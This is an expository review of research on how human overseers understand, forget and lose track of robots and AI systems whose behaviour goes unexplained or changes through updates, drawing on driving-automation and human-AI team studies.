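A trusted robot stops explaining itself in order to follow plans its overseer would not expect, so the more relevant question is how well people learn unnatural behavior. Dragan and Srinivasa repeated their test with 24 new people after changing what counted as efficient for the robot's arm. The arm now moved more at the shoulder and less at the wrist, the opposite of how people reach for things. Accuracy rose from 34 percent, about the same as guessing, to 48 percent.

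In some of the test situations, the options included the more natural movement from the first experiment. After people watched 13 examples of the robot's real style, they chose the real movement in 43 percent of their answers in these situations, up from 29 percent before. But they chose the natural movement in 48 percent, so their expectations of how an arm should move still slightly outweighed what they had seen this arm do.

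Seeing more examples didn't improve people's accuracy. The researchers showed 13, 21 or 29 examples to groups of 25 people, and accuracy was lowest with 29, even for situations that had appeared in the videos. They suggest that people who see many examples may form a general idea that is less accurate than their memory of particular cases, although the drop could also be chance. Either way, people did not behave like the overseer in the worked example, whose belief in the truth grows with every sighting.

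A route through a building is easier to follow than an arm with seven joints, so the percentages don't transfer to the coffee robot, but the pattern might. If it does, an overseer would find the robot's optimal plans hardest to learn when they depart most from what seems natural, which is also when an explanation would help most.

One reason for the plateau may be that the examples were too much alike. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) draws on a theory of classroom learning in which the first step is repetition and the second is contrast, where the learner sees examples of a concept next to things that fall outside it. The paper interprets the familiarization experiment as partly a case of repetition and argues that people also need counterexamples. For the coffee robot, a useful counterexample would be a closed passage that it will not enter.

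In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) found direct evidence that the mix of examples matters. People watched a simulated self-driving car handle some traffic situations while balancing several aims, including keeping its distance from other cars, driving smoothly and reaching the right lane. They then picked the car's path from four options in each of six test situations. The first experiment kept the answers of 161 people.

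An observer who reasoned perfectly could have worked out the car's priorities from a single well-chosen scene, because every set of priorities produces a slightly different path. Real people did significantly better with examples chosen for an observer who can't tell similar paths apart, though only for one of several ways of modeling that observer. An overseer may therefore be unable to tell two explanations apart in many cases where their predictions differ only slightly, so the 7 to 3 deadlock doesn't necessarily require identical predictions.

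The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with their performance (0.03). Performance seemed to depend on whether they had seen each of the car's strategies. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging. Those who had seen only one strategy appeared to conclude that the car always used it.

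This is the clearest evidence here that unexplained examples can leave a person worse off than no examples. It needs some caution, because Huang and colleagues noticed the pattern while exploring their results and then defined a count of "helpful" examples to fit it. The count correlated strongly with performance (0.83), but this was in the same data. When they showed a new group of people examples of every strategy, the benefit was only marginally significant.

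If the pattern holds for overseers, they are more likely to choose the wrong explanation in the coffee errand. Someone who sees the robot enter a closed passage but never sees it avoid one has the same kind of one-sided evidence that misled people about the car. Watching routine work doesn't supply the missing contrast either. A car on an empty highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive, and most of the robot's trips down an ordinary corridor are just as uninformative. A robot could choose demonstrations to fill such gaps, but one that follows its optimal plan shows only what the day's tasks require.

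### Cooperating without learning the rule

People can also adapt to a robot without carrying what they learned into a new situation. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022), 27 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a soup can or a notepad. The robot tried to infer which object the person wanted and then helped to reach it. It recognized the target sooner if people exaggerated, for example by pushing well to the left for an object only slightly to the left. The researchers call this way of interpreting the joystick the robot's convention.

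One group had to discover the convention by trial and error, and another received written descriptions of it. For the third group, the robot nudged the arm along an exaggerated path while helping. Eight of the nine people in that group adapted after one or two tries. The ninth never adapted and pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel the nudges.

The researchers then moved the objects to a new position and turned off the robot's help. In all three groups, people's joystick movements indicated the target only 2 to 4 percent more clearly than before the training. Jonnavittula and Losey interpret this as a sign that people had not internalized the convention. They also point out a simpler explanation, that people may have known the rule but had no reason to exaggerate their movements once the robot stopped helping.

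The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also asked people to predict how the robot would interpret a given push of the joystick. It does show that people who cooperate well with a robot in one setting may not visibly do so in the next. The participants operated the robot and got immediate feedback on their guesses, whereas an overseer who only watches gets less feedback. The group given written descriptions improved no more than the others, so this result is not evidence that explanations work better than watching.

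### What a good result adds

Most of the coffee robot's trips succeed, and often the overseer sees only that the coffee arrived. As the earlier example of five unseen deliveries showed, a delivered cup makes it less likely that the robot is faulty, but it doesn't help the overseer tell which route a working robot took.

An overseer can learn more from a robot's success when they also see the robot's method. If the overseer believed that a locked door closed the passage, seeing the robot come out at the far end with the coffee would correct that belief. But if only a sign closes the passage, a robot that knows the sign is out of date and a robot that ignores signs will both deliver the coffee, so the successful trip gives the overseer no reason to favor one explanation over the other.

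People can also come to trust a robot more when it gets a good result by a puzzling method. In the block experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, trust rose even when the robot dug out a buried block instead of taking the one within easy reach, although the researchers had predicted that trust would fall. Among people who watched the robot dig, ratings of how well they understood its process rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 among the 22 people who watched it take the easy block. After the videos, the two groups differed significantly in their process ratings but not in overall trust.

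The people who saw the odd method noticed that it was harder to follow, but they still trusted the robot more. They had been told that it was supposed to work in the easiest way, which contradicted what they saw, and the researchers didn't ask how they resolved the contradiction. They might have decided that the robot couldn't see the nearer block, that it preferred the buried one, or that the instructions were wrong. Each explanation fits the successful result but would lead them to expect something different on the next task.

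People's ratings of their own understanding may also depend partly on whether the robot succeeds. Another 21 people learned that a block was heavy and that the robot might or might not be able to lift it, then watched it try and fail. The video showed them that the robot couldn't lift the block, but their process ratings fell by 0.70 standard deviations. This understandable failure lowered ratings more than a baffling success did. The questionnaire may explain part of the drop, because it asks whether people understand why the robot "completed the task" in the way it did, and this robot never completed the task. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire needs changes before it can separate a clear view of the robot's process from a negative opinion of it.

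*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports an online study of a robot that runs on a large general-purpose AI model. People watch videos of the robot attempting 16 tasks. After each one, they rate how surprised they were by its behavior and whether they had enough information to predict the outcome. The second question is about whether the robot would succeed, which people can often predict without knowing how it will do the task.

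## What people forget when a machine runs without trouble

An overseer can fully understand the coffee robot when it explains in March that the closed passage is now open, and still forget this by September. Research on robots offers little evidence about such forgetting, because few studies follow the same people for long. According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most studies of robots in public places cover isolated encounters or combine the encounters of many users. The best evidence comes from drivers who use adaptive cruise control.

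Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows down to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The controls don't show its limits. It may miss a stopped car, a traffic cone or a motorcycle near the edge of the lane, and on a bend it may brake for a truck in the next lane. Much like an overseer, the driver has to know these limits, watch the road and take over when needed, even though nothing goes wrong on most trips.

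### How researchers score a driver's knowledge

The usual test is a list of statements about what the system can and can't do, some of them false. In a 2013 study, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology used 35 statements, which drivers rated from 1 ("totally disagree") to 6 ("totally agree"). The score depended on how far each rating was from the correct answer. Huang, Yan and He (2023), in *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, express the same idea as a percentage:

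Score = (100 / N) × Σ (5 − |R − P|) / 5

N is the number of statements, R is the driver's rating of a statement, and P is the perfect answer, which is 6 for a true statement and 1 for a false one.

Suppose a driver has just read that the system may miss motorcycles, and rates their agreement with that statement as 6. Two months later, the driver rates it 4, and the score for the statement falls from 100 to 60. A test that only counts right and wrong answers would not detect this partial forgetting, because a 4 still counts as agreement.

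Counting right answers also rewards people who tend to agree. In the survey by Huang, Yan and He, 34 of the 49 statements were true, so a driver who agreed with everything would get 69 percent right without knowing anything. They therefore also calculated each driver's sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true statements the driver agrees with, F is the share of false ones, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A driver who agrees with 84 percent of both kinds scores 0, while one who agrees with 84 percent of the true statements and 16 percent of the false ones scores about 2.

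These tests are more like counting the differences between two models than asking people to predict what a system will do. A driver could know that the system may miss motorcycles and still fail to predict that the car is about to speed up toward one.

### Warnings that faded

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, covers the 2013 experiment and a later one on real roads. In the 2013 experiment, three groups of 17 people used a driving simulator. One group read a correct description of the cruise control, another read an idealized description that left out its problems, and the third read an incorrect one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks, using the same cruise control.

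With experience, the other two groups' beliefs moved toward those of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read the idealized description learned about the problems by encountering them. For drivers who had read the extra warnings, the problems they never encountered tended to disappear from their answers.

The drivers' behavior changed too. They worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato assumed that they would do less of it when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. Drivers given the extra warnings were already less alert to the supposed problems on the second drive, after only one drive without trouble.

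For this group, however, forgetting made their model of the system more accurate, because the extra problems they stopped expecting did not exist. The simulator experiment shows that drivers forget warnings that their experience doesn't confirm, but the warnings they forgot were false, so the experiment isn't evidence of drift.

The road experiment comes closer. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove a test car along the same route ten times in two months. Again, limitations that the drivers did not experience tended to disappear from their mental models, but these limitations were real and came from the manual. The car had not changed, so the drivers' understanding of it had become less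 accurate on those points. That part of the gap grew, which is drift, but the drivers were also learning other things about the system, so their models may still have improved overall.

Trust did not reflect this loss. Learning, acceptance and trust all followed the power law of learning, in which practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. The law is usually written as the time for the first attempt at a task multiplied by n^(−b), which gives the time for the nth attempt, where b depends on the task. If b is 0.3, the second attempt takes 19 percent less time than the first, but going from the ninth attempt to the tenth saves less than 2 percent of the original time. In the road experiment, all three had stabilized at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours at the wheel, and none declined afterward.

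Drivers practice using a driver-assistance system on every trip, but they don't practice remembering a limitation that never comes up. Similarly, someone overseeing a robot could forget what it can't do while still giving it the same high trust rating every month.

In the simulator, trust grew steadily among the drivers who were correctly informed of the system's limitations, even though they encountered the problems. It also grew among the drivers given extra warnings, though it started lower. Trust kept falling only among the drivers given the idealized description, and it did not recover. This is an argument for having a robot explain its weaknesses early to keep its overseer's trust.

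### Why a true warning fades

Beggiato and colleagues explain the fading through how memory works. They describe a driver's mental model as a network of pieces of knowledge, or nodes, activated by experience. Following another car activates what the driver knows about keeping a distance. If no motorcycle ever appears at the edge of the lane, nothing activates the warning about motorcycles, and it gradually drops out of the network.

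Inference could produce the same result. Suppose a driver is 90 percent sure that a warning is true and expects the problem to show up on one drive in five if it is. After ten drives without the problem, the Bayesian reasoning described in the previous section lowers the driver's confidence in the warning to about 49 percent. The driver still remembers the warning but has sensibly decided that it was probably exaggerated.

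The two explanations differ when the relevant situation never arises. Ten drives without a motorcycle give no evidence about how the system handles motorcycles, so a careful reasoner would stay at 90 percent. Only forgetting, or a careless inference from generally good performance, would lower that figure. The reported results don't separate forgetting from inference, and both may have contributed. In the simulator, inference could account for much of the change, because the extra problems didn't appear on a road where drivers had reason to expect them.

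Suppose the coffee robot has explained that it can't detect glass doors. If its overseer has forgotten this, a reminder may be enough. But if the overseer has concluded from months of safe deliveries that the problem no longer exists, they may not believe the reminder.

Some warnings may also have little effect from the start. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) gave 16 drivers detailed instructions about two automated driving modes, including what each could and couldn't do, just before a drive of about 45 minutes near Gothenburg. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car in the more advanced mode. The participants still misused the automation and confused the modes, whichever of two displays they saw. The researchers attribute much of this to ideas about automated cars that the participants already had. Since the participants had little time to forget the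 instructions, the result suggests that people can hear an explanation and still act on their earlier beliefs.

### New owners who learned by driving

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) found that car owners knew slightly more about their adaptive cruise control after several months, whereas one might expect them to know less if unused knowledge fades. For this study, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, they recruited 39 people who had recently bought their first car with the system, and 37 completed it. The owners took the same test six times in about six months. They judged 20 statements true or false and described how the car would respond in three traffic scenes.

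The average score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 percent, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Owners answered about 90 percent of the questions about the system's functions correctly at the start, and this changed little afterward. The gain came from questions about its limitations, where the average rose from 57.5 to 65.9 percent, or about one more correct answer out of 15.

Owners' confidence grew more clearly than their accuracy, which improved only slightly. They rated how sure they were of each answer on a four-point scale, and the average rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 (p < 0.001).

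Carney and colleagues then sorted the owners into four groups by their knowledge and confidence on the last test:

| Group at the end | Owners | First score | Last score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge, high confidence | 10 | 75.3 | 90.5 | +19.2 |
| High knowledge, lower confidence | 8 | 62.5 | 87.5 | +2.8 |
| Low knowledge, high confidence | 12 | 70.6 | 67.0 | +18.5 |
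| Low knowledge, low confidence | 7 | 62.8 | 51.6 | +8.9 |

The way the researchers formed the groups partly explains why half of the owners appear to have learned and the other half to have forgotten. Anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to end up in a low group, and would then seem to have declined. The second and fourth groups started with almost the same average, so their first scores didn't predict which owners would improve. Carney and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why some owners improved and others didn't.

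The third group should most worry anyone who relies on a human overseer. Its average fell by 3.6 points, less than one question on a 23-question test, so these 12 owners, about a third of the sample, probably knew about as much at the end as at the start. But their confidence that they understood the system rose almost as much as that of the owners who had become experts, apparently because their six months of driving had mostly gone well.

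Some of the owners' answers that were marked wrong may have been right for their own cars. The test was based on a typical system, but the owners drove various makes, whose systems differ in what they can detect.

Larger surveys of people who own cars with more advanced automation found a similar mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Drivers' Mental Model, Trust, and Reliance*, questioned 357 owners of cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and 357 people who didn't own one. The owners trusted the system more but understood it no better. Trust and reliance tended to be higher among people who had used the system longer, leveling off at about six months. Drivers who understood the system relatively well trusted it less.

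In the survey by Huang, Yan and He, 287 people in China who owned cars with similar automation rated the 49 statements. Those who had owned their car for more than a year had lower graded scores and lower sensitivity than newer owners, but the percentage of right answers showed no clear difference. Forgetting could explain this, but because each person took the survey only once, so could differences between the cars or between early and later buyers. The two surveys are therefore weak evidence about how one person's understanding changes over time, though neither suggests that owning an automated car for longer is enough to understand it.

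A short course can teach drivers more than months of use. *Longer-term exposure vs training* (Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, 2022) found that after six months, the new owners knew more than drivers from an earlier experiment who had almost no training, but less than drivers from that experiment who had received a short, extensive introduction to the system. The comparison can't show how much of that introduction the trained drivers would still have remembered after six months.

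### What rare events teach

How much people learn from experience depends on what happens to them. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) used a driving simulator to control what drivers experienced. They gave 16 people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control a short written overview, then had each of them drive four times, about a week apart.

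Each drive contained five planned events. For both groups, three were routine cases that the system could not handle properly, such as fog, traffic cones at the edge of the lane or a line of slow traffic. For one group, the remaining two events were harmless, such as a bridge or a row of billboards. For the other group, they were rarer problems, such as a car straddling two lanes or an oddly shaped cement truck. The researchers had no suitable crash data, so they used their own judgment to decide which problems counted as rare.

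After every drive, participants rated 54 statements and said how confident they were in each rating. The scoring penalized confident mistakes, with at most 15 points for a right answer and as many as 30 points off for a wrong one. Scores rose over the four sessions in both groups. The group that encountered rare problems averaged 8.1, while the group with only routine problems averaged 5.8 and needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one.

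Drivers in the rare-event group met rarer problems and also more of them per drive (five instead of three), and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of rarity and number. The number of problems seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the routine group had met nine by the end of the third session and still scored lower than the rare-event group had after five.

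A more serious problem is that nobody took the knowledge test before the first drive. With only eight people in each group, the drivers who met rare problems might have known more from the beginning. They already scored higher after one session, and the two groups then improved at similar rates. We would also expect this pattern if the groups had started out unequal.

Drivers who had experienced rare problems reported lower trust (3.6 against 4.7 on the questionnaire), but they were not more cautious about routine problems. They switched off the cruise control in 15.6 percent of those events, compared with 25.8 percent in the routine group, perhaps because fog and traffic cones seemed minor after a car weaving across the lane.

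Another simulator experiment supports the idea that people learn from experiencing a failure. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) studied 26 people, some of whom already used the system. It reports that drivers had a more accurate mental model of the cruise control after they experienced it failing, but their trust in it did not change.

### Learning and forgetting in the same driver

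The German drivers lost knowledge, while the American drivers gained it on average. Both results can be true if people learn what they experience and forget what they have only read or heard.

The two groups of drivers began with different knowledge. Those in the road experiment had just read the manual, so they started with a full list of warnings that they could forget. They then drove the same route repeatedly and met the same situations each time. The new owners had learned on their own, and at first they correctly answered little more than half the questions about limitations. Over six months of ordinary driving in different traffic and weather, they learned some of the limitations they hadn't known. The simulator drivers in the 2023 study met new problems on every visit.

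Average scores can also hide losses. A new owner who learned about three limitations by encountering them and forgot two others would show a gain of one, roughly the average change that Carney and colleagues found. Their report gives totals for functions and limitations, but neither it nor the 2023 study separates the limitations an owner had encountered from those that never came up. Beggiato and colleagues did compare the two, but with only 15 drivers.

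This account fits all four studies, but it has not yet passed a direct test. Such a test would give each participant a set of true warnings, let half of the situations they describe arise over the following months, and compare what the participant remembers about each half. It would also need to run longer than these studies, because a workplace might keep the same robot for years. The simulator studies lasted weeks, and the longest of the four lasted six months.

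### From cruise control to a quiet robot

None of these studies varied whether the machine explained its actions. The researchers changed what drivers read beforehand or what they encountered on the road, and no group received continuing explanations. We therefore can't be certain that drivers' understanding faded because the machine didn't explain itself. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of limitations from time to time, which is a reasonable conclusion from the fading, but they didn't test whether reminders prevent it.

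An owner's manual explains a machine once, at the beginning, so the owner's situation is fairly similar to that of someone whose robot explains itself early and then stops. The robot's user, too, will probably remember the facts that something keeps reminding them of, and risk forgetting the rest.

For the coffee robot, this would affect some facts much more than others. Suppose it has explained that the passage is open and that it can't detect glass doors. Seeing it take the shortcut reminds the overseer of the first fact each time. But if there are no glass doors on its usual rounds, watching successful deliveries never reminds them of the second. When someone later sends the robot to the new wing, where the doors are glass, the overseer may have forgotten that it can't detect them.

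An overseer also sees less than a driver does. Drivers sit in the car for every kilometer, while people at the highest level of trust in the coffee game watched about a quarter of the robot's trips. At that rate, if the robot makes ten trips a week, an overseer is still reminded of the passage two or three times. An overseer who has stopped watching gets no reminders and could forget even the facts behind the robot's everyday behavior. In this respect, the driving studies may understate the problem.

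In other respects, they may exaggerate it. A manual lists many limitations at once, whereas a single explanation about a passage the overseer walks past every day could be much easier to remember. Forgetting can also help, as it did for the drivers given false warnings. An overseer who decided that the robot gets lost on the third floor may drop the idea without any explanation if months pass with no reports of trouble there.

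We can learn less from the driving studies about robot actions that are both unexpected and successful. A driver on an uneventful trip has nothing to explain, but an overseer who sees the robot enter a closed passage has to make some sense of it. An overseer is in much the same position as that driver only if they find the coffee on the table without having watched the robot.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a guide robot for several weeks and could let it ask bystanders to move out of the way. They tried out its features at first, then used them more deliberately. Some grew more confident as they became familiar with its movements and descriptions, but the confidence of others stayed level or fell in the third week. One participant who had first refused to let the robot speak to bystanders later found it better at getting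 them to move. The study shows how understanding can develop with a communicative robot, but because the robot kept describing its surroundings, it doesn't show how much people still understand after a robot stops explaining.

People may also carry expectations from one of a machine's abilities over to another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) discusses cars that both drive and converse, and treats as an open problem whether experience with one ability gives people accurate expectations about the other. For instance, after a driving mistake, a good conversation might lead a person to accept the car again before its driving has improved. The paper calls for observing the same users repeatedly, including what they later choose to delegate and how closely they monitor the car, because favorable ratings alone are weaker evidence.

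## When the robot changes and the person is not told

An overseer with a perfect memory can still have an outdated picture of the robot, because the robot may change after its last explanation. Suppose the coffee robot explains its deliveries to ten rooms in March, and the overseer can then predict its route to every one. In April the robot discovers a second shortcut, which changes its routes to three of the rooms. In May, new navigation software makes it avoid the busy lobby, which changes the routes to two other rooms. The overseer still remembers the whole March explanation but can now correctly predict only five of the ten routes. This loss of accuracy is drift, even though the overseer's beliefs have not changed.

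In June the robot also starts delivering parcels on the fourth floor, where the overseer doesn't know which doors it can open. Repeating the March test would miss this part of the drift, because all ten rooms in the test are on the old rounds. A fair test would also need some situations from the robot's new work.

The April change may be the hardest to notice because it came from the robot's own discovery, not from something a person installed. People watching a learning agent consider that it might still be learning, but *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that these inferences had almost disappeared by the last stage of observation, when the agent's behavior had settled. An overseer who trusts the coffee robot after months of steady deliveries may likewise assume that it has finished learning.

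The overseer's outdated beliefs can also affect what the robot learns. *MILE* (2025) presents a method for training robots from the moments when a person steps in. The method assumes that the person can accurately predict what the robot will do, which the paper lists as a limitation. If the coffee robot were trained this way and the overseer kept stopping it at its new shortcut, it might learn to avoid a good route.

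### A better assistant and a worse team

The clearest experiment on updates used a software assistant, not a robot. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to decide whether boxes were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. For each box, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every answer would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

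Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. Its failures followed a rule about the boxes' visible features. For example, it might fail on boxes that were both blue and square. The researchers set the correct answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, but they saw their winnings after every choice and could gradually work out the rule. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of the paper, reports that people learned the rule more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's failures followed it without exception.

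The game lasted 150 boxes. At the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For one group, the update was compatible with what they had learned. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. For a third group, accuracy rose but the rule for when Marvin failed stayed the same.

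The compatible update improved teams' results. The incompatible update lowered them below those of teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because players had to learn a new rule. Their results dropped after the update and then settled again.

The payoffs show how much an outdated rule can cost. Suppose blue squares make up 20 percent of the boxes and Marvin always fails on them. After the compatible update it fails on three quarters of them, and after the incompatible one it fails on a different 15 percent of the boxes. The average earnings per box, in cents, would then be:

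| Player | Before | After compatible update | After incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps using the old rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Learns the new rule | n/a | 3.4 | 3.4 |

These results, which are calculated rather than measured, show that a player who understood the old Marvin perfectly could do worse after the incompatible update than one who had never understood it at all. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how an update has changed a system's reasoning. It similarly argues that the problem is worst for people who already know the system and are confident in it.

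The experiment may exaggerate how much unlearning a rule hurts players. Both the compatible and the incompatible update increased the number of features in the rule from two to three, which made it harder to learn. Players with the compatible update could ignore the extra feature and still avoid every error, whereas the others had to learn a harder rule from scratch.

### Scoring an update, and paying for a better score

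Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails everywhere the old version succeeded. The incompatible update in the table scores 65/80, or about 0.81.

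Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained pairs of programs to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new. Across two types of program and all three tasks, the new version always performed better overall, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60 percent of the cases that the old version had gotten right.

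To raise the score, they add a penalty during training:

L_c = L + λ × D, where D = L if the old version was right, and 0 otherwise

L is the usual training loss, which grows as the new version gives less weight to the correct answer. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere. Training could then leave one old error in place to prevent one new error, and could even lower overall accuracy slightly to preserve answers the old version got right.

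In the tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but pushing the score toward 1 could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users and got a better trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. Personalizing the penalty makes sense for a robot with one overseer, because a new error does less harm where that person already checks.

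Like the coffee robot's detour, the penalty gives up some performance to fit what the person already believes, without correcting the belief.

An update can also score well and still cause a serious problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients. Even if all the remaining errors are new, the score is 93/95, or about 0.98. The doctor's few new mistakes would involve elderly patients, because the doctor had stopped checking the AI's predictions for them.

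The score has another limitation for robots, because it compares only their results, not their methods. If the robot delivers the coffee every time before and after it finds its second shortcut, the score is a perfect 1, even though the overseer can no longer predict the route.

### Changes that people miss

Players in the box game saw the result of every choice, which made a change in Marvin's errors fairly easy to detect. People often have less information. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs from a list of possible matches. Each list came from one of two face-recognition programs, chosen at random, one from 2017 and the other from 2021. After each search, people guessed whether the program had changed since the previous search.

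People correctly judged whether the program had changed 48.87 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change in 57 percent of the cases where there was one and in 62 percent of the cases where there was none. Yet the old program returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20, and people could see the number of matches when they compared searches.

People did rate the new program as more accurate, so they noticed the better results but didn't realize that a different program had produced them. The new program found 76 percent of the correct matches in the researchers' own test, compared with 54 percent for the old one, but the share that people identified from the results rose only from 56 to 63 percent. The photograph usually changed between searches, which made the programs harder to compare, and eight searches gave people little time to form expectations.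 An overseer who has watched the same delivery for months might notice a change more easily.

Telling people about an update doesn't ensure that they understand it. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who knew that a new program was available and could switch between it and the old one. Over two weeks, the users developed conflicting theories about how each program worked. Some thought the old one was slower, although both returned results in the same amount of time.

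People who know they are using something new may start to explore again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of 246 people who moved from the language model GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, they had settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests, but with GPT-4 their phrasing became about as varied as a typical beginner's. These people had chosen the new model, so they had a reason to experiment that someone whose model changes without notice does not have.

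There are now many examples of language models changing without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested a chatbot from the French company Mistral with the same questions every day for a month. On September 27, 2026, its judgments abruptly became more cautious. For five of the eight quantities measured, every daily value after the change fell outside the range of the values before it. The main change visible to a user would have been a new name for the incognito mode.

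People often can't learn about these changes from companies' public records. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer access to their models. Eight published release notes, but no more than four documented changes in how existing versions behaved. None of the seven with a comparable chatbot disclosed exactly which version the chatbot used. The same name can also refer to a series of different models, as "deepseek-chat" did through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

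Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a company must disclose or retest a change to a model. The rules are based on shifts in the model's abilities, in its answers to a fixed set of prompts, or in surrounding parts such as safety filters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) instead proposes that businesses building on a model test each update and block any that breaks their requirements. An employer could apply either idea to a robot, but a test of whether deliveries succeed would miss a change of route, as the compatibility score does.

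### Testing an update where it looks best

Some drivers test updates themselves. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which drives the car while a person supervises. One driver tried each new release on the same sections of road and stopped using it on any section where it did something really bad a few times. This is a sensible way to compare two versions, but it can't reveal new errors on other roads.

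Testing an updated agent in a familiar setting can mislead people about whether it has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a simulated experiment in which people corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. The researchers then offered them a version that fitted the corrections better, and warned that updates could also make the agent worse. One group watched the old and new versions side by side on the grid where they had just made corrections. When the update made the agent worse across a range of grids, this group chose the older version only 42 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for people who saw a grid chosen to bring out the difference.

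When the researchers installed updates automatically, 74 percent of the updates improved the agent on the grid where people had corrected it, but only 65 percent improved it across all the grids. An overseer who corrects the coffee robot in the main corridor and then checks it there would be checking the place where the update is most likely to have helped.

Evidence from cars also suggests that trying an updated system has mixed effects. Jimin Kim's doctoral thesis, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), examined updates that carmakers send to cars remotely. People who had tried a collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it but didn't understand it any better. People who had tried a system that helps control the car did understand it better, though they were not necessarily more confident. Features shared by the old and new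 systems were associated with better understanding, and inconsistencies with more difficulty. Overseers may therefore have most trouble with the parts of a robot that now behave differently, which fits the result of the box game.

None of these studies updated a physical robot and then tested whether the person who had long overseen it could still predict what it would do. For cars, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* calls for studies that change what the car can do and check whether drivers recognize its new limits.

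### Does an update that removes errors need an explanation?

If the new robot fails less often, people who only need the result don't need to be told how it changed. Someone waiting for coffee benefits from a more reliable robot without knowing its route, just as the player who accepted everything earned more after either update. *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a promotional feature in the St. Louis American on Toyota-backed research, similarly reports that drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to systems that require nothing from them, such as automatic emergency braking.

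An update that reduces accidents can still mislead an overseer who has to catch the remaining errors. Suppose new software lets the coffee robot detect glass doors but makes it miss low obstacles in dim corridors. The robot now has fewer accidents overall, but the overseer, who remembers the old warning about glass doors perfectly, still watches it at the doors and looks away in the dim corridors, which they consider safe.

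If the update lets the robot detect glass doors and introduces no new errors, not telling the overseer does much less harm. They waste time watching the doors, but every remaining error is still somewhere they expected one. They might stop the robot unnecessarily as it approaches a door, so even this update is worth mentioning if stops are disruptive. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and Mason judge how much a driver-assistance system has changed by mapping the connections between its components, including the driver, and comparing the maps from before and after an update. They suggest that this could help determine when drivers need more education.

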